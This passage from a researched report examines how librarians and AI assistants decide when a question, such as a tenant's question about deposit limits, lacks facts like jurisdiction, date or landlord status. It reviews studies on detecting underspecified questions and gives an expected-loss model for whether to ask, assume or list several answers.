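| | Correct | Incorrect | Total | Share correct |
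|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian clarified | 72 | 24 | 96 | 75% |
| Librarian could have clarified but didn't | 21 | 12 | 33 | 64% |
| No clarification needed | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| All | 98 | 36 | 134 | 73% |

The difference is therefore about 11 percentage points, not the 52 that one might infer from "73% against 21%". Librarians clarified 72% of all 134 questions, which is the main reason the share was as high as 73% among those they answered correctly.

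The subtraction assumes that librarians correctly answered every question that needed no clarification. If some of the 12 incorrect answers were to those questions, the 64% would be higher and the difference even smaller. The sample is also small. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +30 points, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or none.

Librarians also chose for themselves which questions to clarify. They may clarify harder questions more often, which would hide part of the benefit of clarifying. Or more careful librarians may both clarify more and search better, which would exaggerate the benefit.

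Individual chats can show how a clarifying question would have helped. One user asked whether a 15-year-old could start "diving classes". The librarian spent several minutes on scuba websites and reported that beginners' classes start between the ages of 12 and 16. The user had meant driving classes. Asking what kind of diving the user meant would have exposed the typing error. The librarian would then have needed to ask which state the user was in, because the age at which people can learn to drive varies by state.

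### Objections to asking

In a 1986 article on what he called the face value rule, Patrick Wilson challenged the assumption that librarians need to clarify every reference question. Other library researchers hold that almost every question does need clarifying, with some exceptions, such as when someone asks when the library is open.

The chat study offers some support for both sides. The team judged that only 24 of the 592 chats (4%) needed no clarification. But librarians still correctly answered nearly two thirds of the factual questions they could have clarified and didn't, so they didn't always need to clarify to get the answer right.

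One of the team's examples shows how hard this is to judge. A user couldn't find the Writ of Execution form "online with the other forms", and the librarian replied with a link to form EJ-130. The researchers classed the request as needing no clarification, but EJ-130 is California's form, and other states have their own. The librarian may have known the state from the library website the user came through, in which case asking would have wasted the user's time. If not, the librarian assumed the user needed California's form without saying so.

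Logan, Barrett and Pagotto (2019) pose a more direct challenge in *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users*. They analysed 473 chats from a service shared by Ontario's universities: all 217 from the second half of 2016 in which the user's exit survey included a neutral or dissatisfied response, and 256 chosen at random from those with only satisfied responses. They recorded whether the librarian asked at least one question about what the user needed, along with other behaviours such as transferring the chat to a colleague.

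In a logistic regression that held the other recorded behaviours constant, the odds of a neutral or dissatisfied survey were about twice as high when the librarian had asked a clarifying question (coefficient 0.679, p = 0.002).

This doesn't establish that the questions annoyed people. Confusing or difficult requests are more likely both to prompt questions and to end badly, and the analysis did not control for difficulty. Only 15% of users in the period completed the survey. Earlier research also suggests that users generally don't mind being asked. Marsteller and Mizzy found a negative response from the user in only five of 270 chats. In a study at Western University in Ontario, library students who asked real questions tended to be dissatisfied if the librarian asked them nothing, though Logan and colleagues acknowledge that library students may expect a reference interview when other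 users don't.

In the comments, one user complained that the librarian hadn't understood the request "even though I gave the person enough info". Logan and colleagues conclude that users want to be understood without having to explain at length, but they still regard clarifying questions as necessary. They measured satisfaction, not whether the answers were right, so someone who gets the wrong state's deadline in a single friendly message may still leave an excellent rating.

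### Questions about law

Librarians who handle legal questions routinely ask about place and date. A guide from EveryLibrary, an American group that campaigns for libraries, suggests asking which jurisdiction the user needs (federal, state, local or international) and whether they need the law as the legislature passed it or as it stands today.

The question about date leaves out a version of the law that matters in many disputes. The tenant with the May 2024 deposit needs the law as it stood that month, which may differ from both the current text and the text the legislature first passed. An assistant that borrowed this question would need to add "or as it stood on a particular date".

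The Maryland Thurgood Marshall State Law Library's *Best Practices for Legal Reference* (2025) puts "Where is this happening?" first in its list of clarifying questions. In its example, a caller wants to change their child support payments. The librarian finds the Maryland websites, points out the forms and looks up the number of the local court's help centre before the caller mentions that they live in Delaware and divorced there. The guide recommends asking at the start where the caller lives. That would have worked here because the caller lived and divorced in the same state. For a caller who had divorced in Maryland and then moved to Delaware, "Where is this happening?" would be safer, since the case might still belong to the Maryland court.

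The guide also suggests asking what the person wants to accomplish today, whether they have already filed a case and in which court, and whether they have any paperwork. The paperwork can help when users don't know the legal terms. In one example, a man asks for a form for a "mandible", but his papers have the word "mandamus", a type of court order.

Librarians ask these questions for a more limited purpose than an assistant would. In *The Rules of Law*, Fox (2026), a law librarian with 40 years' experience, explains that a legal reference interview aims to identify resources for the user to consult, not to find the answer. Every US state prohibits practising law without a licence (the "unauthorized practice of law"). According to Fox, librarians may not give legal answers or advice, or choose a form for someone, even if they are licensed lawyers.

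The Maryland library distinguishes legal information from legal advice in a way that staff can apply at the desk. Legal information is objective facts about law or procedure. It doesn't require personal details, and it broadens a person's options. Legal advice is an opinion about what someone should do, based on the specifics of their situation, and it narrows their options. Staff can find a source and show someone how to use it, but they can't say what a law means or how it might apply.

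In one of the guide's examples, a landlord demands money for repairs after the tenant has got the security deposit back. The tenant asks, "Can they make me do that?" The guide tells staff to turn this into a request for information about security deposit returns. The tenant then gets the relevant law but has to work out alone whether the landlord can make them pay.

Asking for the state is well within these limits, because it only determines which state's law the librarian looks up. Asking a Californian tenant how many homes the landlord owns, and then replying that the limit is $4,000, applies the law to that tenant's case, which looks more like advice by the Maryland library's test. Librarians' practice is therefore a good guide to asking about place and a partial guide to asking about dates, but it helps less with the facts about status that an assistant needs to give the tenant a figure.

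## Detecting which facts the answer depends on

An AI assistant answers questions about recipes and spreadsheets as well as law, so it has to work out each time whether the answer depends on jurisdiction and which other facts matter. Developers have four main ways to do this. They can classify the question as complete or underspecified, answer it for several cases and compare the results, have a model guess what is missing and then check the guess, or turn the governing rule into a checklist and compare it with the user's facts.

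### Classifying the question

The simplest method is to give a model the question and a definition of "underspecified", and ask it for a label. If the label is "underspecified", the assistant then looks for the missing fact.

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) offers an early test for whether an answer depends on place or time. It counts a question as dependent on place if two places have different correct answers, and applies the same test to dates. "When was the last time states were created?" depends on place, because the answer is 1996 for Nigeria and 1959 for the United States. Existing datasets had few such questions because their builders had often discarded them as ambiguous, so Zhang and Choi made more by deleting place names from ordinary questions.

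They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the labels. On new questions, it was right 93.8% of the time about dates but only 80.7% about places. About 30% of the questions it flagged as dependent on place were not, so an assistant that asked for a location at every flag would often have asked unnecessarily.

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) looked for every kind of missing information, including unclear references and undefined standards such as "best". They tried ten models as classifiers and chose Qwen3-4B, which labelled 71% of a main test set correctly and 77% of a smaller set that an expert had checked. They then ran it on four common question-answering datasets. The share of questions it flagged as missing information ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions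 take several steps to answer.

The classifier gets about one label in four wrong, so these shares are only rough estimates. But the flagged questions do seem to lack needed information. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did worse on them, and scores rose in seven of eight comparisons after a model filled in the missing details. GPT-4o's score on Google search questions rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so these gains are an upper limit, and an assistant that had to ask users for the details would probably gain less.

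The definition in the prompt also affects what the classifier flags. Su and Cardie's GPT-4.1 classifier called half of the clear questions ambiguous. Their prompt told models that a question is ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of almost any question. A developer could instead ask the classifier whether the correct answer would change in another state, on another date or for someone with a different status.

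The classifier would still need legal knowledge. The question about a rent-stabilized apartment in Queens has one answer, but the same question about an apartment in Fresno is underspecified because the answer there depends on the landlord's holdings. Nothing in the wording shows that they matter. Labeling a question as underspecified also doesn't identify which fact the assistant should ask about.

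### Comparing answers for different cases

An assistant can also test directly whether a fact is material. For "How large a deposit can my landlord ask for?", it would work as follows:

1. List places, dates and statuses that fit what the user has said.
2. Look up the rule for each combination and answer the question.
3. Put the answers in a common form, such as months of rent.
4. Change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes.

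The table starts from a large corporate landlord in California in 2026 and a tenant who is not a service member, except in the last row.

| Change | Limit before | Limit after | Is the fact material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home is in New York | One month | One month | Not on this evidence |
| Home is in Texas | One month | No statewide limit | Yes |
| Landlord took the deposit in May 2024, home unfurnished | One month | Two months | Yes |
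| Landlord is a person with one rental house | One month | Two months | Yes |
| Tenant is a service member | One month | One month | Not on this evidence |
| Tenant is a service member, and the landlord is a person with one rental house | Two months | One month | Yes |

An assistant that compared only California and New York would conclude that the state didn't matter. Military service matters only when the landlord is small, so an assistant that started with a corporate landlord and changed one fact at a time would miss it. The assistant therefore has to try combinations of facts, and four places, two dates, two kinds of landlord and two kinds of tenant already make 32. It needs fewer answers if it settles the place first and then varies only the facts that the law there mentions.

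The answers must also contradict each other, not just differ. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, contrast "Where is the Colosseum?", which "Rome" and "Italy" both answer correctly, with "What is the capital of Georgia?", where the answer is Tbilisi or Atlanta depending on which Georgia is meant. In their system, one model writes up to ten candidate answers, and another judges whether each pair agrees, contradicts each other or does neither. A classifier then learns to distinguish invented answers, which tend to contradict all the others, from real ambiguity, which produces contradictions spread across many pairs.

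That approach needs a small change for legal questions. "California's limit is one month's rent" and "Texas has no statewide limit" are both true, so a model comparing the full sentences would find no contradiction. The assistant should remove the state names before comparing the limits.

The comparison can only find differences that the model can recall or look up. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish a question's correct answers from the subset that a particular model can produce. For example, a model that can recall only the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book* has one answer to the question of who voiced the snake, so it detects no ambiguity. Across a dataset of ambiguous questions, even the strongest model they tested could produce far fewer answers than existed.

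To estimate a model's subset, Tang and colleagues ask it several times for all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, then answers that question separately. They keep the answer only if the model reliably gives it again. A developer could use the same check to drop a deposit limit that the model attributes to Ohio but doesn't repeat when the question names Ohio. The check wouldn't catch a wrong limit that the model repeats every time.

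An assistant can know that deposit law varies by state without knowing any state's limit, and it can ask for the state and then look up the rule. Tang and colleagues argue that a model with only one answer has no alternative it can usefully act on, but this seems too pessimistic for legal questions.

Models may also fail to use the place they are given. When Zhang and Choi added the place to each question, a system that searched Wikipedia gave the right answer for that place 25.0% of the time. It gave an answer that was right for at least one of the places on their list 30.7% of the time, so some of its errors were correct answers for somewhere else. If an assistant compares its answers for California and Texas but gives the California limit for both, it finds no difference and doesn't ask. Current models are much better, but chatbots in the 2026 election tests still gave outdated rules for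 states the researchers specified.

Asking a model the same question several times and looking for disagreement won't reliably reveal a missing fact, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this with documents that give ordinary words a special meaning, much as California and Texas define "security deposit" differently. They withheld the definitions and put 761 multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash. It got 229 wrong, and on 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Its stated confidence was also little help in spotting the errors. Asking a second model is not much safer, because DeepSeek also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong.

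These were missing definitions rather than missing places, but a model that assumes the United States by default could be just as consistent. The assistant therefore has to vary the place deliberately. *Location Not Found*, a 2026 project on multilingual models, instructed annotators to write questions that name no place but whose answers vary by place, and to list the answers. To check that varying the place works, a developer could do the same for deposits, listing the correct limit for each state.

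If the sampled answers name the places they apply to, the assistant can use those names to word its clarifying question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a system that builds its questions this way, for example from one answer that begins "in the US" and another that begins "in Canada". But when the sampled answers are wrong, the question can confuse the user.

### Guessing what is missing and checking the guess

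A model can also name the missing fact directly, without working through the alternatives, but it may name something the user has already provided. Jain and Garimella (2025) reduce this risk in *Knowing What's Missing* with a method they call Identify-then-Verify. They tested it on passages, some of which lacked the information needed to answer a question.

A small model first makes five separate guesses about what information the passage lacks. The method uses five because a single guess is unreliable, and the rate of disagreement between guesses levels off after about four. A program converts the guesses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and picks the guess most similar on average to the others. A larger model then searches the passage for the information guessed to be missing. The method labels the passage sufficient if the model finds that information and insufficient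 if it doesn't.

On questions about BBC news articles, this method was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for a model that judged directly whether the passage was sufficient. The final check corrected up to 37% of the errors left by the guessing step. But on FaithEval, a benchmark that requires the answer to appear almost word for word in the text, the method scored 57.6%, compared with 78.1% for the direct judgment, because the checking model accepted reasonable inferences. When Jain and Garimella told the checking model to accept only explicit statements, the score rose to 90.2%. They made that change after studying the errors, so the higher score partly reflects tuning to the benchmark.

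An assistant would search the conversation instead of a passage, and it would also have to choose how strict to be. If a tenant writes that the flat is in Fresno, a checker that requires the state to be named would make the assistant ask which state Fresno is in. A lenient checker might take "I live in Houston" as the location of the flat. The checker should accept inferences only from what the tenant says about the flat.

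The greater weakness is that the check confirms only that a fact is missing from the question, not whether it affects the answer. Most questions about deposits omit the number of bedrooms, which wouldn't change any of the limits above. Choosing the most typical of five guesses also favours obvious facts. If four guesses mention the state and one mentions military service, the method discards the latter.

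Models can be poor at choosing the right fact even when they understand the problem. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can pick the right question from a list when a puzzle lacks at most one necessary fact. It defines a puzzle as underspecified if the stated facts and rules don't determine the value to be found. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the right question is how many she started with.

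The best models chose the right question for more than 90% of the school mathematics problems, but only about 50% of the logic puzzles and 47% of the planning puzzles. To find out whether the puzzles were too hard, Li and colleagues gave the models complete versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one complete version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles, but chose the right question for only 37.4% of them.

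That test is lenient because the logic puzzles have true-or-false answers, and a model could have guessed some of them. The percentages are also out of date, since the models date from 2024 and early 2025. But in the LexPilot tests, Claude Opus 5 still often failed to ask a relevant question about an incomplete case. Even if an assistant calculates deposit limits perfectly from complete facts, a developer still has to test whether it asks about the landlord's holdings or about something irrelevant.

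### Turning the rule into a checklist

Researchers have worked on deriving questions from the text of a rule since at least 2018, when *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo et al.) introduced the ShARC dataset. It has 948 extracts from rules on subjects such as benefits and traffic law. In one example, a person working in Canada asks whether they must keep paying UK National Insurance. The rule applies only to the first 52 weeks abroad, so the right response is to ask how long they have been away.

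At each turn, a system must answer yes or no, decide that the rule is irrelevant, or ask a follow-up question. The best full system at the time chose correctly in 61.9% of cases. People who answered an ideal system's questions reached the right conclusion 93% of the time, compared with 68% for people who read the rule themselves. *E3* (Zhong and Zettlemoyer, 2019) improved on the early systems by extracting the separate conditions in a rule, checking which ones the conversation had settled, and turning the rest into questions.

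The same procedure works for deposits. Suppose a tenant writes, "I'm about to rent a house in Fresno from a retired teacher who wants two months' rent as a deposit. Is that allowed?" The demand is lawful only if California's exception for small landlords applies. The assistant lists the exception's requirements and marks each one as met, failed or unknown.

| Requirement | What the tenant wrote | Mark |
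|---|---|---|
| The home is in California | It is in Fresno | Met |
| The landlord is a person, or a company whose members are all people | A retired teacher | Met |
| The landlord owns no more than two rental properties, with no more than four homes between them | Nothing | Unknown |
| The tenant is not a service member | Nothing | Unknown |

If the assistant treated "unknown" as "failed", it would tell the tenant that the teacher is breaking the law. But the teacher may own only that house, and the tenant could lose the house by refusing a lawful demand. If the assistant treated "unknown" as "met", a service member might overpay by a month's rent. A requirement that is known to have failed settles the answer. If the tenant adds that the teacher owns six rental houses, the exception doesn't apply, the limit is one month's rent, and the assistant no longer needs to ask about military service.

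This works because all the requirements must be met. When meeting any one of several requirements is enough, failing one doesn't settle the answer. Saeidi and colleagues found that 13% of a sample of their rules had no phrase such as "all of the following" to show whether every requirement had to be met or just one, so a model can misread such a rule and ask too many questions or too few.

Computer code can distinguish unknown facts from false ones. In Toles, Balwani and colleagues' *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025), a model converts the eligibility rules for 82 New York City benefits and services into short programs. Each program starts with no information about the user. When it reaches a missing value, it stops with an error that triggers a question. The program then runs again with the reply, and it never requests facts that earlier replies have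 made irrelevant. This method raised GPT-4o's score for identifying eligible households from 35.7 to 55.6 out of 100, with almost the same number of questions. The models still made mistakes, such as asking for a child's age before finding out whether the household had any children.

Some requirements need a further mark. *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh) separates conditions that the facts contradict, conditions that the facts don't mention, and conditions that depend on how one interprets the law, such as whether the landlord with two companies counts as small. The paper tested whether models can apply these categories on only six traffic cases, too few to show how reliable the models are.

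A model should build the checklist from the text of the law, not from memory. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, the document's own definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%, while a definition the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%. On real contracts, the original definition corrected only about half of the errors. Systems that search for relevant passages can also miss the definition. In the contract tests, it appeared in only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages retrieved.

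### SPEC and the Colorado unemployment cases

The strongest test of a checklist on legal questions comes from *Learning When Not to Decide*, a Stanford University paper by Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026). They worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them the guidance it uses to train the staff who decide unemployment claims. They wrote 250 questions about matters such as quitting and dismissal for misconduct. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for a decision, so the correct response was "inconclusive".

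Four systems that retrieve relevant passages before answering received the same Colorado statutes and guidance. With a standard prompt, they handled most complete cases correctly but recognised only 15% of the incomplete ones on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases. The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination", which probably made the systems less likely to withhold one.

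A stronger prompt told the models not to assume unstated facts and to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing.

| System | Complete cases correct | Incomplete cases correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| NotebookLM, standard prompt | 90% | 8% | 44% |
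| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stronger prompt | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 3, stronger prompt | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, stronger prompt | 68% | 90% | 80% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |

GPT-5.2 now caught most of the incomplete cases, but it also refused to decide many complete ones. Other techniques strengthened both effects. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 explore several lines of reasoning and look explicitly for gaps, it recognised 96% of the incomplete cases but decided only 53% of the complete ones correctly.

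SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists) uses three separate prompts to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main test. After a search for the relevant law, the model first extracts a checklist of requirements without judging the case. In the second prompt, it compares each requirement with the facts and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it "unaddressed". In the third, it reviews these marks, can overturn them, and decides whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. SPEC then either decides the case or lists what is missing. Combining all three prompts into one reduced accuracy on incomplete cases from 89% to 75%, and combining only the fact check and the review reduced it to 70%.

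Afane and colleagues define the information gap G as

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by facts F in q}

Here q is the question, F is the set of facts extracted from it, and R is the set of requirements derived from the law. A system should decide only when G is empty. Read literally, the formula puts failed requirements in G along with unknown ones, so a claimant who clearly failed a requirement would get "inconclusive" instead of "ineligible". SPEC avoids this in practice, since it decided 90% of the ineligible cases correctly, and its instructions say that unstated facts remain unknown. A developer who builds from the formula should change it to

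G = {r ∈ R : F shows neither that r is met nor that r has failed}

and then remove any requirement that can no longer affect the result. For the Fresno tenant, G would at first contain the landlord's holdings and the tenant's military status. After the reply about six houses, it would be empty.

SPEC's advantage depends on how many cases are incomplete. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which staff sought more facts in 87% of real claims, and they expect SPEC's lead over other methods to be larger on such claims. The lead would grow over most of the systems in the table, but not over GPT-5.2 with the stronger prompt. If 87% of cases were incomplete, GPT-5.2 would score about 87% overall (0.87 × 90 + 0.13 × 68), two points behind SPEC, with fewer model calls. Real claims also contain vague and conflicting accounts, which are harder to handle than facts that a researcher has cleanly removed.

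Every case was from Colorado, and every system received Colorado's law. The study therefore tests whether a system detects missing facts about a case, but not whether it detects that the jurisdiction is missing. If a developer loaded Colorado's guidance for a user in Ohio, SPEC could complete the checklist, find no gaps and give a confident answer under the wrong law.

An assistant for the general public has to establish which jurisdiction applies before it builds a checklist, for instance by comparing a few states' answers and asking for the state if they conflict. It also needs the applicable date. A checklist based on California's current law doesn't include whether the home was furnished, so the assistant would never ask a tenant who paid a deposit in May 2024, when that still mattered.

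## Deciding whether to ask, assume or answer for several cases

When a question lacks a material fact, an assistant can look for it elsewhere before asking the user. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, tells them to fill gaps from context, files and web searches first, and to ask only if they are still uncertain (OpenAI, 2025).

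### What the assistant may already know

The best evidence is usually something the user said about the case. A tenant who mentioned "my flat in Fresno" ten messages ago has already identified the state. OpenAI wanted its models to assume that earlier context still applies where that is plausible, considering how much time has passed between messages. However, ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, and users may not realise this. The assistant may then ask for something the user remembers telling it.

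An uploaded lease can be even better, because it normally gives the address, the start date, the rent and the landlord's name. But it may be a template from another state, or the lease for the home the tenant is leaving. The assistant should check that the address and date fit the question before relying on them.

Saved memory, where an assistant keeps facts from earlier conversations, is less reliable. A note such as "Lives in Fresno" may be two years old, and it describes the user rather than the case. People often ask about deposits because they are about to move, so a saved address is especially likely to be wrong for those questions.

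Account settings may give a country, but a parent or employer in another country may pay for the account. A device's location shows where the phone is, which was the wrong state for the student in Houston. Software that hides a user's location can also make the phone appear to be in the wrong country. The user's language is even weaker evidence of jurisdiction, because millions of people in the United States speak Spanish or Chinese at home. The Brown University audit found that models often answered questions written in Chinese with China's rules.

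OpenAI has since given this subject more attention in a new edition of the Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026 and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a subsection headed "consider context carefully" covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the guidance also covers context from tools, and describes this as the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory. Understanding what a user intends is a slightly different problem from finding out which law applies, because a memory that correctly records a user's preference for short answers can still contain the wrong address.

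### When a question is worth asking

If the assistant has checked all this and still isn't sure of the state, the uncertainty may not matter, because several states can have the same rule. The assistant should therefore group the possible states by the answer that applies in each.

For example, a tenant who is about to rent an ordinary flat from a large property company asks about the deposit limit. From the conversation so far, the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the flat is in California, a 36% chance that it is in New York and a 4% chance that it is in Texas. California and New York both set the limit at one month's rent, so the assistant can group them and be 96% sure of that answer while still being unsure about the state.

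Four quantities then determine whether to ask:

- g is the probability of the likeliest group.
- H is the harm a wrong answer would do.
- r is the chance that asking brings a useful reply, meaning one that leads to the right answer.
- c is the cost of asking, mainly the user's time and patience.

If the assistant assumes the likeliest group, it is wrong with probability 1 − g, so its expected loss is

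(1 − g)H

If it asks, it always pays c. With probability r, the reply leads to the right answer and there is no further loss. Otherwise the assistant falls back on the same assumption as before, so its expected loss is

c + (1 − r)(1 − g)H

Asking has the smaller loss when

r(1 − g)H > c

Suppose H = 20, c = 1 and r = 0.8. Asking is then worthwhile when 16(1 − g) > 1, or g < 0.9375, so the assistant should ask if it is less than about 94% sure of the answer. For the tenant above, 1 − g is 0.04, so the average benefit of asking is 0.64, which is less than c. The assistant should answer "one month's rent". If it had treated each state separately, it would have set g at 0.6 and asked a question that probably made no difference.

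These values are invented, but a developer needs only the ratio of H to c. One way to choose it is to consider how many unnecessary questions users would accept to avoid one wrong answer. The ratio here is 20. If it were 5, the assistant would ask when the chance of error exceeded 25%, and if it were 100, the threshold would be 1.25%.

The same calculation shows how reliable the existing evidence must be for the assistant to answer without asking. Suppose a device's location gives the right deposit rule 90% of the time and an uploaded lease does so 99% of the time. With H = 20, the assistant should still ask if it has only the location, but not if it has the lease.

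A low r can also make a question pointless. Most tenants can say which state they live in, but few know how many homes their landlord owns. If only one in ten could give a useful reply, the assistant should ask about the landlord's holdings only when its best guess is less than 50% likely to be right. Sometimes nobody can reply, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where a developer tells the model to translate some code and output nothing else. The model picks an environment for the code to run in and names it in a code comment instead of asking. An assistant that fills in a field on a benefits form similarly can't ask, so it needs somewhere to record the state it assumed.

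The formula also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which they often aren't. Suppose the deadline for an appeal is 14 days in one state and 30 in another, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the 30-day deadline applies. If it wrongly says 30, the user loses the right to appeal, which we can count as a loss of 50. If it wrongly says 14, the user hurries unnecessarily, which we can count as a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20 for saying 30 and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for saying 14. If the assistant has to assume a state, it should assume the less likely one and explain why. OpenAI allowed for this in 2025 when it listed "safe, conservative actions" among the possible responses to missing information.

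### Giving several answers

A conditional answer avoids the wait for a reply, but the user has to read rules that don't apply to them and then pick the right one. Let each answer after the first cost d to read, and let m be the chance that the user picks the wrong one. With k different answers, the expected loss is

d(k − 1) + mH

The table uses d = 0.5 and m = 0.02, again only as an illustration, with H, c and r as before.

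| Situation | Assume | Ask | List every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 answers, one 98% likely | **0.4** | 1.08 | 0.9 |
| 2 answers, equally likely | 10 | 3 | **0.9** |
| 20 answers, one 50% likely | 10 | **3** | 9.9 |
| 50 answers, one 10% likely | 18 | **4.6** | 24.9 |

A tenant near the border between England and Wales is in the second situation. One sentence can give both the English limit and the absence of a cap in Wales, and the tenant knows which side of the border the flat is on. Under these assumptions, when the most likely answer has a probability of 50%, listing every answer is best if there are six or fewer, and asking is best if there are seven or more. In practice the cutoff may be lower, because a user is more likely to pick the wrong line from a long list.

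Here too, the choice depends on the number of different answers, not the number of places. Fifty states might have only four rules between them. But if the user then has to find their own state in a list of 50, much of the benefit of having only four rules is lost.

Conditional answers are particularly useful when the user doesn't know the relevant fact. The California tenant who can't say how many homes the landlord owns can still learn that the limit is one month's rent, or two for a small landlord if the tenant isn't a service member. The tenant can then ask the landlord. Suppose two months is the right answer for 30% of such tenants and only one in ten could give a useful reply. The expected loss would be 6 for assuming one month and 6.4 for asking. It would be only 2.5 for listing both answers, even if one tenant in ten picked the wrong one.

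An assistant can also combine the two methods by giving the rule for the two or three most likely places and asking the user to say if the home is somewhere else.

### Estimating what the user means

All of this depends on g, which the assistant has to estimate. Zhang and Choi (2025), who also built SituatedQA, offer a method for doing so in *Clarify When Necessary*. They argue that labeling a question as ambiguous isn't enough, because one meaning is often much more likely than the rest. For example, "She's from Boston" rarely refers to Boston, Georgia.

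They also separate two sources of model uncertainty. The user's request may be ambiguous, which a clarifying question can fix, or the model may lack the information needed to answer, which a question to the user can't fix. An assistant that has no information about Ohio's deposit rule and can't look it up is no better able to answer once the user says the tenant lives in Ohio. The aim is therefore to find questions that the model would answer incorrectly without clarification but correctly with it.

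Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model play both sides of the conversation. The model writes a clarifying question, then answers it ten times as if it were the user. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing, and the share of replies in each group becomes its estimated probability p. The method then calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the replies are spread:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

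The entropy is 0 if all ten replies agree. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to translate a sentence about something "on the trunk". Six of ten simulated users mean the back of a car and four mean a large case, which gives an entropy of 0.97. In another, someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. Eight simulated users mean awards won and two mean nominations, which gives 0.72. If the assistant could ask only one question, it would ask about the trunk.

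Zhang and Choi tested this with a limit on the number of questions. Each method ranked the inputs by uncertainty, and the model received clarification for only the top 10%, 20% or 30%. The tasks were question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models were GPT-3 and two sizes of LLaMA-2.

In question answering, GPT-3 gained 17%, 29% and 49% of the possible improvement from those three budgets. Choosing at random would have gained 10%, 20% and 30%. But a simpler method, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ, did just as well at each budget. On the sentence task, the smaller LLaMA-2 gained 24% of the possible improvement from the first 10% of questions but only 15% from 30%, so some of the extra clarifications made its answers worse.

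The researchers also scored how well each method ranked inputs that clarification would fix above those it wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. INTENT-SIM had the best score in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. These scores are too low to rely on when a decision can depend on whether g is 92% or 96%. Current models may well do better, since the ones tested are several generations old. But the clarifying questions and replies came from a system that had seen the possible meanings, so a real assistant would have found the later steps harder.

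INTENT-SIM would need at least two changes to handle legal questions. It groups replies by meaning, so it would treat "California" and "New York" as different even when the deposit limit is the same. If seven simulated tenants said California, two said New York and one said Texas, the entropy would be 1.16. If the replies were grouped by deposit limit, nine would agree and the entropy would be 0.47. The method also ignores harm, so it could use up the budget on a question about a television programme before reaching one about an eviction. A developer could rank questions by r(1 − g)H instead.

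A harder problem is that the simulated users come from the same model as the assistant. A model that defaults to the United States whenever it reads English may produce ten American tenants, and the assistant will then not ask where the user lives. A developer could instead use real figures on where the product's users live, adjusted for what each user has said.

Even if g is accurate, an assistant that always assumes the rule that applies to 95% of its users is wrong for the same 5% every time. When Zhang and Choi chose meanings in roughly the proportions people intend them, clarifying every question raised GPT-3's score from 51.8% to 61.8%. When every meaning counted equally, the score rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. People with less common meanings had more to gain from a question than the first average suggests. A developer who wants to serve users in Wales or Wyoming may therefore need to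 set H higher than the average user's interests would justify.

### Ask first, state an assumption or stay general

Lawyers normally want the facts before they say anything specific. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held seven workshops with 20 legal experts in August 2023. The experts read realistic questions, some adapted from a legal advice forum on Reddit, and chose how a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should respond. They could pick from seven strategies, from a content warning to recommending what the user should do, or write their own.

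No participant chose the content warning, and few chose to recommend actions. Most votes went to the strategies in between, such as providing relevant information or helping the user work through the question. They most often discussed a chatbot that asks follow-up questions, much as a law firm does in a first call with a client. Several mentioned that the law varies by place, and one was "so nervous" about a chatbot giving advice with so many facts missing.

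Some experts also warned developers against drawing out a lot of personal information, because a conversation with a chatbot generally lacks the legal protection that covers a conversation with a lawyer, and an opponent in court could obtain what the user typed. Another thought that an AI that narrows down the facts and applies the rules to them would start to become the user's lawyer. Librarians also try to avoid moving from giving information to giving advice.

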